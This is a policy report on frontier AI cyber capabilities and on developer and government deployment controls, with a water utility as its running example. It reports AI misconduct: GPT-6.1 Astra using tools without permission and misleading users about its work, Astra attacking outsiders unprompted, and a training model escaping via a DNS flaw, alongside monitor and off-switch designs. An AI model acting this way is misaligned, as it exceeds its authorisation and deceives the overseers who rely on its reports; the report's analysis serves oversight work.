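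Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports, in which Anthropic gives its own assessment of the dangers. This approach seems to put more weight on the argument in each report, whereas OpenAI's cyber decisions start from a written definition that outsiders can read.

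OpenAI also has an exception for competition. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A utility therefore can't treat either policy as a fixed promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies once commonly included halting commitments and procedures for updating the policies themselves.

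### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but chose not to release it to the public. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* reports that Anthropic said the model could exploit critical vulnerabilities. AISI's range tests that month supported the claim. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

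In an encouraging early result, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to Claw Times. But OpenAI soon had a model that was about as capable, GPT-5.5, and by May it was supplying a cyber version to vetted defenders. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos could therefore give Glasswing's members a head start of only weeks over everyone else.

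### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It first warned about Astra the next day. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first at that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence of skill. It is debatable whether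 one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems, but OpenAI took the cautious view that they do.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several restrictions. It trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, added software that watches for misuse, and initially gave the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse would still have had to get past the other safeguards.

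A separate monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but if a company has connected its own software to Astra through the API, the task stops without that chance. If the water company's scheduling agent ran on Astra, a false alarm could stop it halfway through a job.

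In a supply-chain test in September, AISI found that Astra would attack outsiders without being asked when its cyber classifiers were off, which made those classifiers look more important. On 5 November, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. The model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), and OpenAI again limited access to vetted customers.

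### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The reason was the model's behaviour, not a new level of hacking ability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to the user, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

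OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In testing, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). These faults are especially bad in combination, because an operator who could recover from a cancelled work order may not look for the problem if the agent reports that all is well.

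The Citizen also attributes AISI's supply-chain results to GPT-6.1 Astra, but AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. The case against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is based on OpenAI's internal tests, and outsiders don't know what score would have been good enough. OpenAI did give up a flagship release at an awkward time, which is better evidence that its deployment gate can stop a release than any policy statement. Origo reports that OpenAI may train the same base model further, so the decision applied to only one version. By early December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

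### Access for defenders

Strict safeguards hinder defenders, because testing whether a flaw is dangerous often means attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced frequent refusals from frontier models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a two-tier programme described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

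| Access | Models | Permitted security work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for approved defenders | General-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defence | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red, for approved organisations with more sensitive work | Specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber and, for selected customers at first, GPT-6 Cyber | Building and testing exploits on systems they are authorised to attack |

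By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request looks risky. The account checks matter because an attacker could get into Daybreak with an approved user's stolen password, so a utility that gets access also has to protect it.

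Small utilities are eligible, and OpenAI gives them priority for some of its help. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to defenders with few resources, including water and electricity operators, local governments and community banks. It is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares threat information among public bodies, to train an initial group of defenders in the public sector and at water systems. Utilities can also get the models through more than 35 products and services from security companies, which may suit those with no staff to run the models themselves.

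A lack of staff will probably limit small utilities more than the eligibility rules will, because someone still has to test and install each fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* acknowledges that vulnerability reports "do not protect anyone" on their own. A company that starts using the subsidy in December will have only about three months of it left, and new flaws will keep appearing after it ends.

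Operators outside the United States have to wait longer. OpenAI started the subsidy in the United States and said in September that it intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks, but didn't name them. Access abroad has also depended on the developer. In May, OpenAI gave the European Commission and other EU institutions a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic had made no similar offer for Mythos, according to Claw Times. Water utilities in countries that neither company covers have to defend against the same attackers with weaker tools.

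The best evidence of benefit comes from widely used software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model also helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs many servers and industrial devices. The Vanguard USA relays a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux work, or about $1,300 per flaw.

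These figures come from OpenAI and count the flaws discovered. It is less clear how many have been fixed. The Vanguard USA cites a report that the owners had patched all of them, but CNA reports that Mozilla had only begun releasing its fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

There is less public evidence about unauthorised use. OpenAI told reporters in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse by malicious hackers and by groups trying to copy its models' abilities by training on their output. To judge the vetting, an outsider would need to know how many of those attempts succeeded and how many came through approved accounts.

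### Pauses in training

Restricting a model's release does not prevent harm during training, when several of the incidents of 2026 began. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

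During that time, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a serious alarm sounds, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

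The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, and that OpenAI says its monitor caught the breach. That is an improvement on July, when the victim found the intruder before OpenAI did.

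Since November, OpenAI has also had a central off switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job needs Control Room's permission every time it requests output from a model. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. Once a person or system orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. An agent can still do damage in that time, since the one that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

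Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. In December, both companies were still developing more capable models, so these interruptions did not lead to a general halt.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case has to explain why test results support its conclusion, which a list of results does not do.

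A developer might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, and argue that the network has no outside connection, that other models have tried to break out and failed, and that a monitor would stop any attempt. A reviewer can question each part of this argument. For the first, they might ask for a list of every kind of traffic that can leave the network, including DNS lookups. A good safety case could have exposed the September flaw this way before a model did, but only if someone had thought to ask that question.

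On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

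This is a real change in procedure, made in under two months. Its value depends on how rigorously reviewers challenge the safety cases, and OpenAI approves its own. Without an outside reviewer, a safety case can become a defence of a decision the company has already made.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to taking them on, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. The two companies have since carried it out differently. The table compares the agreement between Anthropic and METR, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes it, with the one between OpenAI and Apollo Research.

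| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved |
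| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs the company's approval first.

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

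Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

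In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. He quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Such statements are worth looking for in the reports, because they will show where the evidence was incomplete.

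Even with generous access, evaluators can't stop a release, though they can make a bad decision harder to hide. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models and that how to fund evaluation is still unsettled. Developers also choose their evaluators.

### Can developers guard their own gate?

Developers know their models better than anyone else and can act on that knowledge quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of becoming concerned and introduced new restrictions four weeks later. OpenAI can also restrict every customer's access at once, whereas a utility can only protect itself.

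The company that sets the threshold also runs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if they block a release. It can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February and OpenAI said it would in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well be an improvement, since the old framework didn't prevent the July attack, but an operator still has to check whether a "Critical" rating next year means what it means now.

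Competition makes restraint harder, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Around the beginning of December, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt shared capability thresholds and prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss gains from specialised training, since a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber may be much better at hacking than the model OpenAI built it from but no better at predicting ordinary text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

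A developer's gate covers only that developer's models, and this is the hardest objection to answer. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In July, AISI found that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones. If that lag holds, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027, or later if the recent jumps prove harder to match.

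Withholding a model is still worthwhile if defenders use the delay, which is four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days. In the earlier illustration, finding and fixing one flaw in a pump controller and installing the patch took 132 days, even with AI's help. A utility that began work when OpenAI restricted Astra in September might finish one round of repairs before a comparable open model arrived, but a utility that began in December could easily be too late.

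## What governments require or propose before deployment

Developers and operators can loosen rules they set for themselves, so some governments have written requirements into law. Others rely on voluntary commitments or are still debating bills. The table lists laws first, then voluntary schemes, then bills.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What must happen before deployment | Who can stop it | Status in December 2026 |
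|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for safety components | Vendors and operators of AI that protects critical infrastructure | The vendor checks the system against set requirements and registers it | National authorities | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | The developer tests the model and reduces serious risks | European Commission | In force |
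| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators | The operator manages its cyber risks, including those from suppliers | National authorities | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | The manufacturer builds in security and documents it | National authorities | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
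| China's cybersecurity review | Operators of critical information infrastructure | The state reviews purchases that may affect national security | The government | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large AI developers | The developer publishes safety plans; Illinois also requires audits | No one in advance | California in force, New York from 1 January 2027, Illinois enacted |
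| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No one; developers can opt in | The government gets access for up to 30 days | No one under the order | Framework drawn up but unpublished |
| White House Accord (US) | Six companies, without legal force | Nothing for a particular model; the companies set up controls and audits | No one outside the company | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
| American AI Security Act (US bill) | Developers of covered models | The National Security Agency reviews the model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The agency, unless its review is late | In House committees |
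| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Large AI developers | Independent audits and public reports | No approval step | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Leading AI developers | The developer builds a way to shut its models down | Department of Homeland Security | Proposed in July |

A government body examines a system before use and can withhold permission under only two of these measures, China's purchase review and a bill.

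### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Developers can also help choose those partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

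The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework for reviewing models before release that officials showed to companies on 4 August. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves at most a month to fix any problems the reviewers find.

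The White House decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry, as well as the public, still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

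There is a case for keeping the test secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published one, but a weaker case for keeping utilities from knowing how to become trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming one. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

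### Compulsion by other means

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model away from its users without licensing power. It was worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. More than 100 approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. On 30 June the government lifted the restrictions, except those on Mythos for organisations outside the United States. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) gives these dates.

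A utility whose agent ran only on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for about 18 days, through no fault of its own. The law firm Slaughter and May advises companies that rely on one American provider for critical operations to prepare a contingency plan. It adds that a developer's participation in the voluntary framework does not guarantee against intervention.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order in practice created an involuntary licensing system. It cites the withdrawal of Fable and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The description fits how developers were treated in June, though export controls, rather than the order, compelled Anthropic. Developers bore the burden of a licence without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law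 normally provides.

Secret criteria also invite suspicion of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued to overturn the label.

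### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its name uses the term that federal agencies must now write in place of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page document:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems
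- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

On 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company should form its team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then.

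These arrangements are useful, particularly the controls on unintended access, which address the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. They aren't a deployment gate, because the auditor checks the controls but releases don't need its approval. The Accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

The Accord may still affect court cases. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A developer might have to explain why it has no outside auditor once six of its competitors have one.

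In October, Trump created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological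 weapons.

The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

This rule for late reviews protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also lets models be released unreviewed when the agency lacks capacity. Suppose the NSA has five teams and each review takes one team 45 days, so the agency can finish about 40 reviews a year. If developers submit 60 models a year, at least 20 will reach the market without a completed review. If the NSA reviewed every model in order, the queue would grow until nearly every review was late, so it would have to choose which models to skip.

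The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, took the text from a much longer draft they released in June. That draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a legal basis and $100m a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

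Their main difficulty has been state law. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't agreed to the changes.

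A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models already in use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model the department considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If a utility's agent depends on that model, a shutdown order would stop the agent too, which could disrupt the infrastructure the order was meant to protect.

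None of these bills is likely to bind anyone soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which makes stricter versions more likely to pass, but Trump can veto them.

### State laws on frontier developers

States have moved faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train very large models. Those earning over $500m a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The state can seek up to $1m per violation, but it doesn't approve models. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors,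 according to Crowell & Moring.

These laws cover less of what happened in 2026 than their titles suggest. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly as those involving death, injury, catastrophic harm, or models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. As far as anyone knows, none of these occurred when OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics service. A similar break-in at an American utility might not be reportable either.

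### A water company under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only law in the table that regulates AI by its role inside a plant. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed those for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Suppose the water company operates in the EU and wants to use the AI adviser that recommends a chlorine dose every hour.

Under the EU AI Act, the vendor must first determine whether the AI adviser is high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

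| System at the water company | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors chlorine and closes the outlet | Yes | It directly protects customers |
| AI that recommends the chlorine dose | Probably | A wrong dose can make people ill |
| Agent that schedules repairs | Probably not | Its mistakes mostly cause delay |
| Security agent that can disconnect controllers | Probably not | It serves only cybersecurity |

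The second row is debatable because the preamble describes safety components as parts that a service doesn't need in order to function, but a treatment plant does need to dose chlorine. The last row shows a weakness in the law, since the high-risk rules would probably not cover a security agent even though it could stop water treatment by disconnecting the wrong controller.

A vendor can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision, but the vendor must document that argument. The argument would be hard to make for the adviser if engineers usually accept the doses it recommends.

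The Act puts most duties on the "provider", which is usually the vendor, not the developer of the underlying model. The water company becomes the provider if it builds the adviser itself, or if it repurposes a general-purpose agent for chlorine dosing and thereby makes it high-risk. A small utility could easily become a provider in this second way without realising it.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data and make the system keep logs. Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so the provider must decide how much resistance is enough, with the help of technical standards.

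Before selling the adviser, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets these requirements. This gate has written criteria, but for critical infrastructure the provider itself decides whether the system meets them, without an outside body. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system nationally. National authorities can later inspect the documents, order the system off the market and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

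Once the adviser is running, the water company itself must follow the instructions for using it, assign trained people to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the adviser is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Swapping the underlying model would often count as one, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment and the system still meets the requirements. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an adviser that a plant installs in November 2027 could remain exempt for years.

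### Models, operators and manufacturers in Europe

The Act deals separately with the models behind such systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that they will. They must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. And they must tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, which vendors need to know for their own assessments.

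The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, applies to operators whether or not they use AI. The water company must manage risks to its networks, including those from suppliers. Its directors must approve these measures and can be held liable for breaches. An agent with broad access to the billing system is one such risk, so NIS2 already covers much of what the AI Act leaves out, including the scheduling agent and the security agent. But it does not apply to many utilities with fewer than 50 staff.

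The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers instead of operators. From December 2027, a manufacturer selling a pump controller or other digital product in the EU will have to design it securely, list its software components and provide security fixes for at least five years in most cases, or longer if customers can expect to use it longer. This would spare the water company some of the contract negotiations it now conducts alone. A model that runs only on a developer's computers is generally a service, so the Act may not cover it.

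### Other countries and sector regulators

China comes closest to having a government deployment gate for infrastructure. Operators of critical information infrastructure must assess the national security risk before they buy network products or services, and apply for a government review if a purchase may affect national security. The initial review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 in complex cases, and contested reviews take longer. An AI agent could fall under this rule, although the review focuses more on national security than on the quality of the agent's decisions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are less relevant because they cover services offered to the public, not tools a company uses internally.

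India and Britain rely mainly on general computer law. India can declare a critical computer system "protected", and unauthorised access to it then carries up to ten years in prison. Regulations from 2018 require British operators of essential services to take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed extending those duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Neither country requires a utility to get an AI agent approved.

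Sector regulators sometimes ask for more. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their defences and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. It also lets European supervisors oversee the suppliers on which many firms depend. This oversight could reveal how many firms depend on the same model, but water utilities have no equivalent rules.

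Mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation require power companies to test changes to their most important control systems away from the live system before making them, where technically feasible. An AI component that altered such a system's software would have to pass that test, even though the standard wasn't written for AI.

Most governments also want to hear about failures. The deadlines vary widely:

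| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
| NIS2 | Operator | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month |
| California | Large developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
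| New York, from January | Large developer | 72 hours |
| India | Organisation affected | 6 hours |

The other deadlines, like India's, generally start only when someone notices the incident, so in the Medicare case the report would have come 84 days after the break-in even under a six-hour limit. An earlier warning would have required a rule that the developer search its records and notify the victim, and the deadlines for operators don't impose that duty.

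### The case for mandatory review

A developer that releases a dangerous model may bear only a small part of the resulting loss, just as the utility bears only a tenth of an accident's cost. One release can also affect thousands of utilities.

Governments may also know things that private testers don't. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. An intelligence agency may know which systems foreign hackers are targeting and which flaws they use, so it can judge better than a developer whether a model's skill would matter in practice. That advantage is limited to cyberattacks and weapons, and doesn't extend to operational knowledge such as how to dose chlorine in water treatment.

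An outside review would also reduce the conflict of interest that developers face when they test their own models. The Decoder reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that OpenAI has called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, and notes that such reviews would also favour large, well-funded companies. The proposal could still be right, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason to set the threshold high enough to exempt small developers.

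### The case against it

The most common objection to mandatory review is delay. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 provided for a 90-day review, which was later cut to 30 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies can run the review alongside other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). If he is right, a 30-day review adds little delay, which weakens the objection. A 60-day review is harder to fit in when developers release new versions every month or two.

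A slower release can also hurt defenders. If a 60-day review held back a closed model but not its open rivals, defenders' head start would shrink from 120–210 days to 60–150 days, which may be too short for the 132-day pump controller repair in the earlier illustration. Defenders would lose none of that time if they got access during the review, but Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to get access before the trusted partners do.

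Governments may also lack the staff to review models well. A hurried review could approve a dangerous model and give operators false confidence in it. Gottheimer accepts part of this point and wants more staff and money for CISA. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than it has now. But that money is for CISA's work in general, and under Gottheimer's bill the NSA would do the reviews.

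Foreign models are the hardest problem. An American law can keep a foreign model out of American products, but it can't stop a criminal from downloading one. The voluntary framework excludes open models, so it doesn't cover the models whose safeguards attackers can most easily remove. A mandatory review that included open models could delay American ones while foreign ones stayed available. Reviewing closed models would still prevent some harm, because the most capable models are closed and operators are more likely to connect them to their own systems.

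A well-designed review could address concerns about delay and weak capacity. A law could cover only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, publish the criteria for partners, give defenders access from the first day and fund enough reviewers to meet the deadline. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline, but much of the rest would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department hasn't written. These measures wouldn't solve the problem of foreign models, so utilities would need strong defences even if every American model passed a review.

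### Can a review of the model make a plant safe?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a long-running debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses want to leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third option, regulating the large companies that develop frontier models.

| Question | Which review could answer it |
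|---|---|
| Can the model break into a hardened network? | Model |
| Can the developer keep its own agents contained during training? | Company |
| Can the agent raise the limit on the chlorine dose? | Use |
| Does the safety system have its own sensor? | Use |
| Can staff treat the water without the agent? | Use |

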